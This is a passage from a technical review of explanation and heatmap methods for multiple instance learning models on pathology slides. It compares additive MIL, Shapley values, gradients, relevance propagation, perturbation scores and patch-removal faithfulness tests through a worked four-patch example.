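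The gain on CAMELYON16 has not held up with stronger encoders. Using the UNI encoder, *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) found an AUC of 0.987 for AttnMIL and 0.982 for additive MIL. The additive model also scored 0.016 lower on breast cancer subtypes, 0.030 lower on lung cancer subtypes and 0.007 lower on TP53 mutations. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, but all of them favor AttnMIL. On a fifth dataset, BRACS, both models had a balanced accuracy of 0.38.

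Additive MIL's performance drops more on artificial tasks. Hense and colleagues trained AttnMIL, TransMIL and additive MIL on bags of handwritten digits, with thirty repetitions. In their Adjacent Pairs task, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. TransMIL reached an AUC of 0.92, AttnMIL 0.88 and additive MIL 0.77.

A sum of fixed contributions, one per digit, cannot reproduce these labels. Suppose a bag is positive when its total exceeds zero. The bags {0, 1} and {2, 3} are positive, so the contributions of these four digits must add up to more than zero. But {0, 2} and {1, 3} are negative, so the same four contributions must add up to zero or less. Additive MIL can avoid this contradiction only by letting a digit's contribution vary between bags, which is possible because the digit's attention weight depends on the rest of the bag and a nonlinear head can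 respond to that.

Additive MIL also did worse than TransMIL on a task called Pos-Neg, with an AUC of 0.89 against 0.98. In this task, a bag is positive if it has more *different* digits from the set 4, 6, 8 than from the set 5, 7, 9. A second 4 should add nothing, so its contribution must again depend on the other digits. On Adjacent Pairs, Chraki and colleagues found a smaller gap between additive MIL (0.81) and AttnMIL (0.86), while TransMIL reached 0.95.

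Javed and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint makes the model less expressive, but they found no practical case where this mattered. Results on real slides mostly support this finding. For a task where tissue types might matter only in combination, it would be sensible to compare models trained with and without the constraint.

### Removing a patch changes the other weights

The contributions in the example invite a simple prediction. B contributes −0.5, so removing it should raise the logit by 0.5, from 1.0 to 1.5. In fact it rises by 2.0. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when B leaves, the weights of the other patches double, from 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The new logit is

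$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 0 = 3.0$$

For a linear head, if $o_k$ is the output of patch $k$ and $z$ is the slide logit, removing the patch changes the logit by

$$\Delta_k = \frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,(z - o_k)$$

Removing a patch therefore raises the logit whenever the patch's output is lower than the slide's logit, even if its contribution is positive. In the example, a patch with an output of +0.5 would contribute to the positive prediction, but removing it would make the prediction more positive.

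Large bags do not solve this problem. When a patch has a weight of 0.0001, dividing by $1 - a_k$ makes almost no difference, but the slide logit $z$ is still in the bracket. The change and the contribution are both small, but they can still differ in size or have the same sign when one would expect opposite signs.

### The claimed equivalence with Shapley values

Javed and colleagues make a stronger claim for their scores, namely that they are equivalent to *Shapley values*. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are patches and the payoff $v$ is the logit. Imagine adding the patches to an empty bag one at a time and recording how much each one changes the logit. The Shapley value of a patch is its average change over all possible orders:

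$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{K!} \sum_{R} \big[\, v(P_k^R \cup \{k\}) - v(P_k^R) \,\big]$$

$R$ runs over the $K!$ orders, and $P_k^R$ is the set of patches that come before $k$ in order $R$. Shapley values are attractive because they are the only way to divide the payoff that satisfies certain fairness conditions. For example, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two players who always change it by the same amount get equal shares.

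*Additive MIL* calls the scores "proportional" to the Shapley values in its theorem and equivalent to them in the surrounding text. This difference is harmless because both sets of scores add up to the logit, so proportional scores must be equal unless the logit is zero. More importantly, the theorem as stated does not specify whether the attention weights stay fixed when patches are missing.

If the weights stay fixed, the claim is true and almost trivial. Each patch adds the same amount in every order, so its average change is simply its contribution. If the model recomputes the weights for each smaller bag, as it would if someone actually ran it on that bag, the claim fails. Working through all 24 orders for the example, with the logit of an empty bag set to 0, gives the following values:

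| Patch | Contribution (Shapley value with fixed weights) | Shapley value with recomputed weights | Change in logit when only this patch is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | +2.17 | −1.29 |
| B | −0.5 | −1.91 | +2.00 |
| C | +0.3 | +1.03 | −0.22 |
| D | 0 | −0.29 | +0.11 |

The first two columns of scores both add up to 1.0 but are not proportional. A's value is 1.8 times its contribution, B's is 3.8 times, and D has a negative value even though its contribution is zero. Adding D to a bag takes weight away from the other patches, which lowers the logit in most of the possible bags.

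Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, found the same obstacle in language models. They prove that if some inputs receive more attention than others, attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any payoff. When an input is absent, its attention goes to the remaining ones, so the total stays the same and the absent input appears to have added nothing. Attention rollout fails for a similar reason. A third method, *attention flow*, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow through the network. Its scores are Shapley values for inputs in the same layer, because the method computes the flow once for the complete network and then holds it fixed. However, the payoff is the total flow, not the model's prediction.

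Fixed and recomputed weights are two of many possible choices. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show that researchers have applied Shapley values to models in several ways that give very different results. They conclude that the uniqueness of the Shapley value means little, since it holds only once the game has been defined. Anyone who cites Shapley values in support of a heatmap should therefore say what happens to the model when a patch is absent.

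Additive scores are exact only in that they account for the whole logit of one slide, given the weights the model assigned to that slide. They do not predict what the model would do with a different bag. Hense and colleagues call additive MIL "faithful by design" and so consider tests of its faithfulness inapplicable. That is fair if faithfulness means a correct breakdown of the logit, but a patch-removal test measures the model's output on different bags, and an additive model could do badly on it.

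The terms in an additive version of TransMIL also add up to the logit, but because of self-attention, the contribution at one patch's position may come largely from information about another patch.

### Later self-explaining designs

Even an exact contribution leaves open what it was about the patch that mattered. Kapse, Pati and colleagues (2023), in *SI-MIL*, address this by making the final prediction from features that pathologists can name. An additive AttnMIL branch chooses the 20 patches with the highest attention. For these patches, software outlines the nuclei, sorts them into five types, and measures properties such as their size, shape, texture and spacing. The second branch then predicts the slide label with the formula

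$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{20}\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,\beta_j\,M_{ij} + b\Big)$$

$M_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in patch $i$, $w_j$ is a learned weight shared by all slides, and $\beta_j$, between 0 and 1, expresses how relevant the feature is on this slide. The constant $b$ is added to the sum, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Each product $w_j\beta_jM_{ij}$ is the contribution of one feature in one patch. A user can see, for instance, that irregular nuclei in a patch pushed the prediction towards one subtype.

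The two branches train together, so the first learns to choose patches that the second can use. This recovers most of the accuracy otherwise lost with such features. On lung cancer subtypes, an additive model that used only the untransformed nuclear features had an AUC of 0.84. SI-MIL reached 0.94, and an additive model with embeddings from a neural network reached 0.96. On breast cancer subtypes, the three AUCs were 0.91, 0.97 and 0.97.

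The linear formula, however, explains only what the model did with the 20 selected patches, not why it ignored the others. Attention still chooses the patches, using embeddings that nobody can interpret, and a nonlinear network computes $\beta_j$ anew for each slide.

Chraki and colleagues keep the ordinary AttnMIL design and try to make its attention more informative. Their model, CAR-MIL, has two attention modules that share the encoder and the prediction head. The *factual* module makes the prediction. The *counterfactual* module learns weights that are close to the factual ones but give a lower logit for the correct class. In the four-patch example, moving 0.2 of the weight from A to B would lower the logit from 1.0 to 0.

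Training minimises a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ penalises wrong factual predictions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$ is small when the factual logits exceed the counterfactual ones mainly for the correct class, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ measures the distance between the two sets of raw attention scores. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ balance the losses. The user gets two heatmaps, one showing tissue that supports the prediction and the other showing tissue that would weaken the prediction if given more weight. On a breast slide with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer, the factual map concentrated on the cancerous ducts and the counterfactual map on benign tissue.

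The second map supplies some of the sign that ordinary attention lacks, and accuracy did not fall. The AUC for TP53 mutations rose from 0.74 with AttnMIL to 0.78 with the better of two versions of CAR-MIL. But both maps still consist of attention weights, which do not add up to the logit, and the factual prediction does not use the counterfactual module. The maps also depend on the distance measure in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$. Across BRACS slides, the correlation between the two maps averaged −0.67 when Chraki and colleagues used absolute differences. With a cosine distance, it averaged 0.20 (standard deviation 0.63), so the supporting and opposing maps must have looked very similar on some slides.

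## Computing scores after training: gradients, relevance propagation and perturbation

Gradient methods, relevance propagation and perturbation methods all explain a trained model without changing its design. Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, expect any such method to show which instances matter and which class each one supports. Attention weights show only which instances matter, not which class they support.

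We need embeddings to compute gradients for the four-patch example. Suppose each patch's embedding consists of two numbers, its output and its raw attention score. Patch A has the embedding (4, 1.10), B has (−1, 1.61), C has (3, 0) and D has (0, 0). The exponentials of the raw scores are 3, 5, 1 and 1, which give the same attention weights as before (0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1) and the same slide logit of 1.0.

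### Squared gradients and Gradient × Input

The gradient of the logit $f$ with respect to an embedding $x_k$ gives, for each number $x_{kd}$ in the embedding, the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly. Two simple scores use it:

$$\text{Squared gradient:}\quad \sum_d \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{kd}}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{G×I:}\quad \sum_d x_{kd}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{kd}}$$

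Both take one forward pass, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all patches at once.

In the example, a patch with attention weight $a_k$ and output $o_k$ has the gradient $(a_k,\; a_k(o_k - f))$. The first number is the effect on the slide's logit of raising the patch's output, and the second is the effect of raising its raw attention score. Raising the attention score takes weight away from the other patches, so it lowers the slide's logit if the patch's output is below that logit. B has the gradient (0.5, −1.0), so its squared-gradient score is 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25. A scores 0.90, C 0.05 and D 0.02.

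Patch B ranks first, as it does in the attention heatmap, and again its score has no minus sign to show that it lowers the logit. Squared gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a patch, so a patch that counts against the prediction can still score high.

G×I gives +2.19, −2.11, +0.30 and 0, so the signs are now right. However, the scores sum to 0.38 instead of the logit of 1.0, because the gradient through the attention weights adds 0.99 to A's score and subtracts 1.61 from B's.

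Both scores depend only on how the output responds to small changes in the bag, so they can miss important patches when the output has levelled off. Suppose a model adds up the tumour signal in a bag and caps the logit at 1. If two patches each have a signal of 1, the total is 2, so a small change to either patch leaves the logit at 1. Every gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank, even though these two patches are the only reason for the positive prediction.

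G×I also gives zero to any patch whose embedding is zero, such as D, even if the gradient there is not zero. In deep networks, gradients can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. Hense and colleagues cite this problem, known as *shattered gradients*, as a reason purely gradient-based explanations may be unreliable.

Gradients can also be used to select features instead of scoring patches. In *Improving Interpretability for Computer-aided Diagnosis tools on Whole Slide Imaging*, Pirovano, Heuberger and colleagues (2020) summed absolute gradients over many slides to find the embedding features that mattered most for each class, then scored each patch by its average value on those features. The resulting heatmap shows where the class's typical features occur, which may not be what drove the prediction for that slide.

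### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients (IG) avoids the problem of levelling off by collecting gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a *baseline* bag $X'$ to the real bag $X$:

$$\text{IG}_k = \sum_d (x_{kd} - x'_{kd}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)}{\partial x_{kd}}\, d\alpha$$

IG satisfies *completeness*, which means the scores add up to $f(X) - f(X')$, the difference between the outputs for the real bag and the baseline. In the model with the cap, a baseline without tumour signal gives a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each tumour patch therefore scores 0.5, and together they account for the logit of 1.

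With a baseline of zeros, the four-patch example gives +1.59, −1.10, +0.51 and 0, which sum to 1.0. Software approximates the integral in a fixed number of steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used 50 steps.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues set the baseline to zero, the usual choice. Vu and colleagues object that a vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning in the embedding space. They also reject the dataset's mean embedding, because it tends to favour the dominant class, and randomly chosen patches, because these may come from the same class as the slide and leave little difference to explain. They instead use patches from slides of the opposite class.

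The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose each patch in the example has a baseline patch with the same raw attention score but an output of −2, as tissue from a negative slide might have. The attention weights then stay the same along the whole path, and each patch scores $a_k(o_k + 2)$. The scores are +1.8, +0.5, +0.5 and +0.2, which sum to 3.0, the difference between the slide's logit of 1 and the baseline's logit of −2. B now counts as evidence *for* the positive class, because its output of −1 is higher than the baseline's −2. Anyone who publishes an IG heatmap should therefore name the baseline. With three or more classes, someone also has to choose which one to treat as the opposite class, and regression and survival tasks have no opposite class.

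Vu and colleagues also propose a variant called Contrastive Integrated Gradients. It integrates the gradient of the squared distance between the current logits and the baseline's logits. The scores add up to the squared distance at the end of the path, which is positive whether a class's logit rose or fell. For all the gradient methods they compare, they draw the heatmap from the average of the *absolute* scores of a patch's features, which removes the sign that ordinary IG provides. In the example with the zero baseline, B would appear as the second most important patch, and a user could not tell that it lowers the logit.

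### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity of *relevance* and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\; r_j^{(l+1)}$$

Here $r_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $q_{ij}$ is its contribution to unit $j$ in the next layer. In a linear layer, this contribution is the unit's activation times the connecting weight. The shares add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. This principle, called *conservation*, means that the patch scores should add up to the output.

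Attention needs a rule of its own, because the attention weight that multiplies an embedding also depends on that embedding. Hense and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on Transformers that treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. In AttnMIL, feature $d$ of the slide embedding is $z_d = \sum_k a_k x_{kd}$, and its relevance $R(z_d)$ returns to the patches as

$$R(x_{kd}) = \frac{a_k x_{kd}}{\sum_j a_j x_{jd}}\; R(z_d)$$

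The prediction head in the example uses only the first feature, so LRP assigns the whole logit of 1.0 to that feature as relevance. The four patches contributed 1.2, −0.5, 0.3 and 0 to the feature, so these are their LRP scores.

The four LRP scores are also the contributions one can read directly from an AttnMIL model with a linear head, so LRP adds nothing in that case. It is useful with nonlinear heads and with TransMIL and MambaMIL, where one can't read the contributions directly. In the example, G×I would give the same four scores if one froze the attention weights before computing the gradients, so the two methods differ here only in how they treat attention.

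Other layers need similar treatment. Transformers contain *layer normalisation*, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output unchanged, so the G×I scores that pass through it add up to zero. LRP treats the standard deviation as a constant, which restores conservation. For MambaMIL, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also hold several quantities constant. Where the Mamba layer multiplies two signals, they give each signal half the relevance. G×I would give each signal the full product, so for 2 × 3 = 6 it would assign 6 to each factor, or 12 in total.

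Conservation is only approximate in practice. If the contributions to a unit are 1.00 and −0.99, they sum to 0.01, and their shares become 100 and −99. The *epsilon rule* prevents such extremes by adding a small constant to the denominator. As Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, this constant absorbs some of the relevance and makes the explanation sparser and less noisy. Another variant, the *gamma rule*, favours positive contributions.

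Sadafi and colleagues used LRP on models that classify blood cancers from images of single cells, propagating relevance through the encoder to the pixels. After trying several combinations, they chose one rule for the first layer, the gamma rule for the rest of the encoder, and the epsilon rule for the attention module and classifier. Because the rules can vary, two groups can apply LRP to the same model and get different heatmaps, so the rules belong in the methods section. Stopping at the embeddings would not change the patch scores, because under conservation a patch's total relevance is the same there as at its pixels.

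Because the rule for attention holds the weights constant, LRP scores also leave out a patch's effect on the weights of other patches. Suppose a bag contains only patch A and has a logit of 4. Adding a patch that has an output of 0 and receives three quarters of the attention lowers the logit to 1. LRP gives A a score of +1 and the new patch a score of 0, although the new patch lowered the logit by 3.

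### Single, One-Removed and Combined

Perturbation methods require running the model, but not access to its gradients or layers. MIL models accept bags of any size, so one can leave patches out instead of covering them with something else, as ordinary images require. Innani and colleagues warn that blank or single-colour squares on a slide don't resemble real tissue and distort the scores.

Early and colleagues propose three simple scores:

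$$\text{Single:}\;\; f(\{x_k\}) \qquad \text{One-Removed:}\;\; f(X) - f(X \setminus \{x_k\}) \qquad \text{Combined:}\;\; \text{the mean of the two}$$

A patch on its own has an attention weight of 1, so the Single scores are the patch outputs, 4, −1, 3 and 0. Because Single does not use the patches' attention weights from the full bag, C scores nearly as high as A, although it contributes only a quarter as much to the slide's logit.

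For the same reason, a patch has the same Single score in every bag. Suppose a slide is positive only if it contains both tumour and lymphocytes. A bag with one patch cannot meet this condition, so both kinds of patch score low on every slide, including those that are positive because they contain both.

Single can also fail when one-patch bags are too unlike the bags the model was trained on. On the HPV slide described at the start, the model's prediction score was close to 0, yet every patch had a Single score between 0.95 and 0.97. Hense and colleagues saw this on various slides and suspect that patches without context may not be informative in this task. Training the model on samples of 2,048 patches per slide may be part of the reason.

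Single scores can be negative if they are computed from logits, but not from probabilities. Early and colleagues use class probabilities, so their Single scores can't show that a patch counts against a class. In the example, the logits of 4, −1, 3 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 0.98, 0.27, 0.95 and 0.50. With two classes, one might take 0.5 as neutral, but with more classes there is no obvious neutral value.

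One-Removed gives +1.29, −2.00, +0.22 and −0.11. D has a negative score although it contributes nothing to the logit, because removing it shifts its 10% of the attention to the other patches.

Early and colleagues point out that One-Removed can miss an important patch if other patches support the same class. Suppose a model uses max pooling, so the slide's logit is the highest patch output, and a bag has two identical tumour patches with outputs of 5 and a normal patch with an output of 0. Removing either tumour patch leaves the logit at 5, so both score zero, even though removing both would lower the logit to 0. Tumours often cover many similar patches, so this problem is likely to be common on slides.

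Combined gives the two tumour patches 2.5 each, which corrects the error. In the four-patch example, its scores are +2.64, −1.50, +1.61 and −0.06. But on a slide with thousands of patches, removing one usually changes the output very little, so the Combined score is close to half the Single score and ranks the patches in almost the same order.

Combined also fails when Single and One-Removed both fail. In the task that requires tumour and lymphocytes, suppose the logit is 1 for a bag with both and 0 otherwise, and a slide has two patches of each kind. No patch gives a logit of 1 by itself, and removing any one patch leaves the slide's logit at 1, so all four patches score zero under all three methods.

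### LIME and SHAP on bags

To handle such cases, one has to remove several patches at once. LIME and SHAP, two general-purpose explanation methods that Early and colleagues adapted to bags, run the model on many *coalitions*, or subsets of the patches. They then fit a simple linear model to the results:

$$g(s) = \phi_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k s_k, \qquad \text{minimising}\quad \sum_{s} \pi(s)\,\big[f(X_s) - g(s)\big]^2$$

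Here, $s_k$ is 1 if patch $k$ is in the coalition and 0 otherwise, and $X_s$ is the resulting bag. The weight $\pi(s)$ determines how much each coalition counts in the fit. The coefficient $\phi_k$ is the score of patch $k$.

LIME gives more weight to coalitions that are close to the full bag, while SHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. The four-patch bag has only 16 coalitions, counting the empty one, so the model can be run on all of them. SHAP then gives the Shapley values with recomputed attention weights, which are +2.17, −1.91, +1.03 and −0.29. Weighting all 16 coalitions equally gives coefficients of +1.93, −2.12, +0.74 and −0.41. The model and the coalitions are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the coalition weights $\pi$.

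In the slide with two tumour patches and two lymphocyte patches, SHAP gives each patch a score of 0.25, so it detects all four. But its linear model has only one coefficient per patch, so it spreads the effect of the combination over the patches without showing that tumour matters only when lymphocytes are present. A slide on which each of the four patches added 0.25 independently would have the same heatmap.

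Real bags have too many coalitions to try them all, so the result depends on which ones are sampled. Early and colleagues tested random sampling, which mostly gives coalitions of about half the bag, and *guided* sampling, which picks the coalitions with the highest weights. Guided LIME uses mostly large coalitions, and guided SHAP uses very large and very small ones. Small coalitions isolate the effects of individual patches, while larger ones are more likely to contain patches that interact.

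### MILLI

Early and colleagues also designed their own method, Multiple Instance Learning Local Interpretations (MILLI). They object that LIME and SHAP give equal weight to all coalitions of the same size, regardless of which patches they contain. Removing one decisive patch may reverse a prediction that removing many irrelevant patches might leave unchanged.

MILLI first ranks the patches by their Single scores, with rank 0 for the highest. A function $\pi_R$ of the rank $r_k$ then serves two purposes. It is the probability that a patch enters a coalition, and its average over the patches in a coalition is the weight of that coalition in the linear fit:

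$$\pi(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,\pi_R(r_k)$$

where $|s|$ is the number of patches in the coalition. Two settings control the shape of $\pi_R$. For $\alpha < 0.5$ and $\beta \ge 0$, it is

$$\pi_R(r) = 1 - \alpha - (1 - 2\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{r}{K}\right)e^{-\beta r}$$

On bags of about 30 handwritten digits, Early and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The top-ranked digit then enters a coalition with probability 0.05 and the lowest-ranked digits with probability nearly 0.95, so the coalitions average 16 digits. The researchers explain that they favour low-ranked instances because weak effects need more samples to estimate than the large effect of an important instance. For colon tissue, where the instances did not interact, their settings gave coalitions of about two patches.

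MILLI's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were chosen by grid search for most datasets. Someone with only slide labels would have to choose them using a patch-removal test, and a good result on that same test would then be weaker evidence that the heatmap is faithful. MILLI starts from the Single ranking, so if that ranking is wrong, it concentrates its samples on the wrong patches. Like LIME and SHAP, it produces one coefficient per patch.

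### The example side by side

| Patch | Squared gradient | G×I | IG, zero baseline | LRP | Single | One-Removed | Combined | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +2.19 | +1.59 | +1.20 | +4 | +1.29 | +2.64 | +2.17 |
| B | 1.25 | −2.11 | −1.10 | −0.50 | −1 | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.91 |
| C | 0.05 | +0.30 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +3 | +0.22 | +1.61 | +1.03 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.29 |

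The seven methods with signed scores all rank the patches A, C, D, B, although they differ in the size of the scores and in whether D matters at all. On this slide, a test that uses only the order of the scores could separate these seven methods from attention and squared gradients, which both rank B first, but not from one another.

### What a slide with 10,000 patches costs

Squared gradients, G×I and LRP each need one forward and one backward pass. IG with 50 steps needs 50 of each, so the model processes 500,000 patches in each direction. The gradient methods and LRP must repeat their backward passes for each class the user wants to explain, while each forward pass of a perturbation method gives the outputs for all classes.

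For a bag of 10,000 patches, Single needs 10,000 forward passes with one patch in each, so the model processes 10,000 patches in total, as many as for one ordinary prediction. One-Removed needs one pass on the full bag and 10,000 passes on bags of 9,999 patches, which comes to about 100 million patches. The difference is even larger in a Transformer that compares all pairs of patches, because each One-Removed pass involves about 100 million pairs.

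With AttnMIL, computing every One-Removed score takes only a single forward pass and 10,000 runs of the small prediction head, because the slide embedding without patch $k$ is $(z - a_k h_k)/(1 - a_k)$. Here $z$ is the full slide embedding, and $h_k$ and $a_k$ are the patch's embedding and its weight in the average that gives $z$. This shortcut does not work for TransMIL and MambaMIL, where removing a patch also changes the embeddings of other patches.

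LIME, SHAP and MILLI need one forward pass per coalition. The linear model for this slide has 10,001 coefficients, and determining them without further assumptions requires at least 10,001 coalitions. With that many coalitions, each containing half the patches on average, the MIL model processes about 50 million patches.

The linear fit adds further computation. Early and colleagues report that MILLI's computation scales as $CnK^2$, for $C$ classes, $n$ coalitions and $K$ patches, compared with $CK$ passes for Single and One-Removed. The square arises because fitting $K$ coefficients by least squares involves every pair of patches. Early and colleagues used 1,000 coalitions on the colon images, which had 264 patches on average. A slide with 10,000 patches and 10,000 coalitions would take about 14,000 times as much computation as one of those images, because $K^2$ grows about 1,400-fold and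 $n$ grows tenfold.

Hense and colleagues call methods whose computation grows quadratically with the number of patches practically infeasible for slides, and they regarded Single as the only perturbation method feasible for bags of up to 24,000 patches. Grouping neighbouring patches into, say, 200 regions and scoring the regions could make the other methods feasible, but patches within a region would no longer have their own scores, so the heatmap would be coarser.

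### What the scores explain in each type of task

In classification, gradient methods and LRP usually start from the logit of one class, while Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues compute Single from the class's softmax probability. The choice can change a patch's score. For example, a patch that adds 1 to the logits of both lung cancer subtypes counts as evidence for each when scored by logit, but it leaves the probabilities unchanged. To explain why the model chose one subtype over the other, one can use the difference between their logits instead.

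In regression, zero often has no special meaning. Suppose a model predicts a score of 50 for the DNA repair defect HRD. If a method's patch scores add up to the output, they total 50, and most tissue might look like evidence for a high score. Retraining the model to predict the difference from a *reference value*, as Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues did with the clinical cutoff of 42, reduces this total to 8. Where no clinical cutoff exists, the median of the training data can serve as the reference.

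Subtracting 42 from the trained model's output would change neither the gradients nor the attention weights, so it would not be enough for most methods. It would work for Single, because each patch's prediction would fall by 42 and zero would become the dividing line. Retraining also changes the attention heatmap, which then shows the patches the model attends to when predicting whether the score is above or below the reference. Because retraining produces a new model, anyone who wants to explain an existing one should check that the two make similar predictions.

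In survival prediction, the quantity to explain is the risk score $r$. Gradient methods start from $r$, and perturbation methods record how it changes. For LRP, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues first divide the risk score among the intervals with G×I. If $h_k$ is the hazard in interval $k$, $\ell_k$ is its logit and $S_k$ is the probability of surviving past the interval, the relevance of the interval is

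$$R_k = \ell_k\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial \ell_k} = \ell_k\, h_k \sum_{u \ge k} S_u$$

The LRP rules then propagate these relevances back to the patches. A hazard of 0.5 has a logit of 0 and so receives no relevance. Positive scores are therefore evidence for a higher risk relative to a patient with an even chance of surviving each interval, rather than relative to the average patient. If most hazards in a dataset are well below 0.5, low-risk evidence may dominate the heatmap even for a patient with above-average risk.

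The division among intervals is also inexact. For hazards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the risk score is −1.44, which is 0.50 below the reference patient's −0.94. The four relevances are −0.399, 0, 0 and +0.044, which add up to −0.355 instead of −0.50. Users can still compare the patches on a slide, but the patch scores can't be read as units of risk.

### Properties of the methods

| Method | Signed | Class-specific | Depends on the rest of the bag | Works on any MIL model | Passes for 10,000 patches |
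|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No | No | Yes | No, needs attention | 1 forward |
| Additive MIL | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the attention weights | No, needs an additive design | 1 forward |
| Squared gradients | No | Yes | Yes | If differentiable | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| G×I | Yes | Yes | Yes | If differentiable | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| IG | Yes, relative to the baseline | Yes | Yes | If differentiable | 50 forward, 50 backward |
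| LRP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, needs a rule for each type of layer | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Single | Only if the output has a natural zero | Yes | No | Yes | 10,000 forward, one patch each |
| One-Removed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10,001 forward, nearly full bags |
| Combined | Partly | Yes | Very little on large bags | Yes | Single and One-Removed together |
| LIME, SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 10,000 forward, plus a linear fit |
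| MILLI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | As for LIME and SHAP, plus Single |

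## Testing a heatmap by removing patches

If a heatmap is faithful, removing the highest-scoring patches should change the model's prediction quickly, and removing the lowest-scoring patches should leave it unchanged for longer. The patch-removal test, also called patch flipping, measures this difference. It needs neither patch labels nor slide labels, because it compares the model's predictions with one another.

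One can remove patches by leaving them out of the bag, as the perturbation methods do. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that the reduced bag is still a normal input for the model, an assumption the next section examines. Their benchmark extends the test from the 2024 study by Hense and colleagues to regression and survival models, and adds a statistical comparison of methods.

### The procedure

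For one slide and one heatmap, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Sort the patches by score, from highest to lowest.
2. Split them into 100 groups of equal size, so that the first group holds the top 1% of patches.
3. Run the model on the full bag, remove the first group, run the model again, and continue until no patches are left. For the empty bag, give the model an array of zeros.
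4. Repeat the removal in the opposite order, starting with the lowest scores.

Each order produces a curve of the model's output against the share of patches removed. The area under the patch-removal curve (AUPC) is

$$\text{AUPC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f(X_m)$$

where $X_m$ is the bag after the removal of $m$ groups and $f$ is the model's output. When the most relevant patches go first, the output should fall early, so a low AUPC is good. When the least relevant patches go first, a high AUPC is good. The Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) combines the two:

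$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUPC}_{\text{least relevant first}} - \text{AUPC}_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

A higher SRG means a more faithful heatmap. Reversing the order of the patches swaps the two areas and changes the sign of the SRG, so random scores have an SRG of zero on average. A negative SRG means the heatmap ranks the patches worse than chance.

### The four-patch example

The bag in the running example has patches A, B, C and D. Their outputs are 4, −1, 3 and 0, and their attention weights are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. With so few patches, each one forms its own group, so the sum is divided by 4 instead of 100. The empty bag has a logit of 0.

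The model recomputes the attention weights after each removal. Without A, for instance, the weights of B, C and D become 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, and the logit is (−5 + 3 + 0)/7 = −0.29. The table shows every logit for two heatmaps, one based on the patches' contributions to the logit and one based on attention. The attention heatmap ranks C above D here, although their attention weights are equal.

| Heatmap and order | Removed in turn | Full bag | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Empty | AUPC |
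|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, most relevant first | A, C, D, B | 1.00 | −0.29 | −0.83 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Contribution, least relevant first | B, D, C, A | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Attention, most relevant first | B, A, C, D | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Attention, least relevant first | D, C, A, B | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The contribution heatmap has an SRG of 2.94 − (−0.28) = 3.22, the highest that any order of these patches can reach. The attention heatmap has an SRG of 0.50 − 1.38 = −0.88. Its top patch is B, the only one that lowers the logit, so removing B first triples the logit when it should reduce it.

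The test uses only the order of the scores, so the signed methods from the previous section all have the same SRG of 3.22. Rescaling or recolouring a heatmap also can't improve its SRG. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest also testing whether the size of a patch's score matches the patch's influence on the output, measured in the output's own units, such as points of the DNA repair score HRD.

### AOPC-R, an earlier measure

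Early and colleagues had already brought a test without instance labels to MIL. They adapted the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues introduced in 2016 for ordinary classifiers. It removes one instance at a time, most relevant first, and averages the fall in the output for the class of interest:

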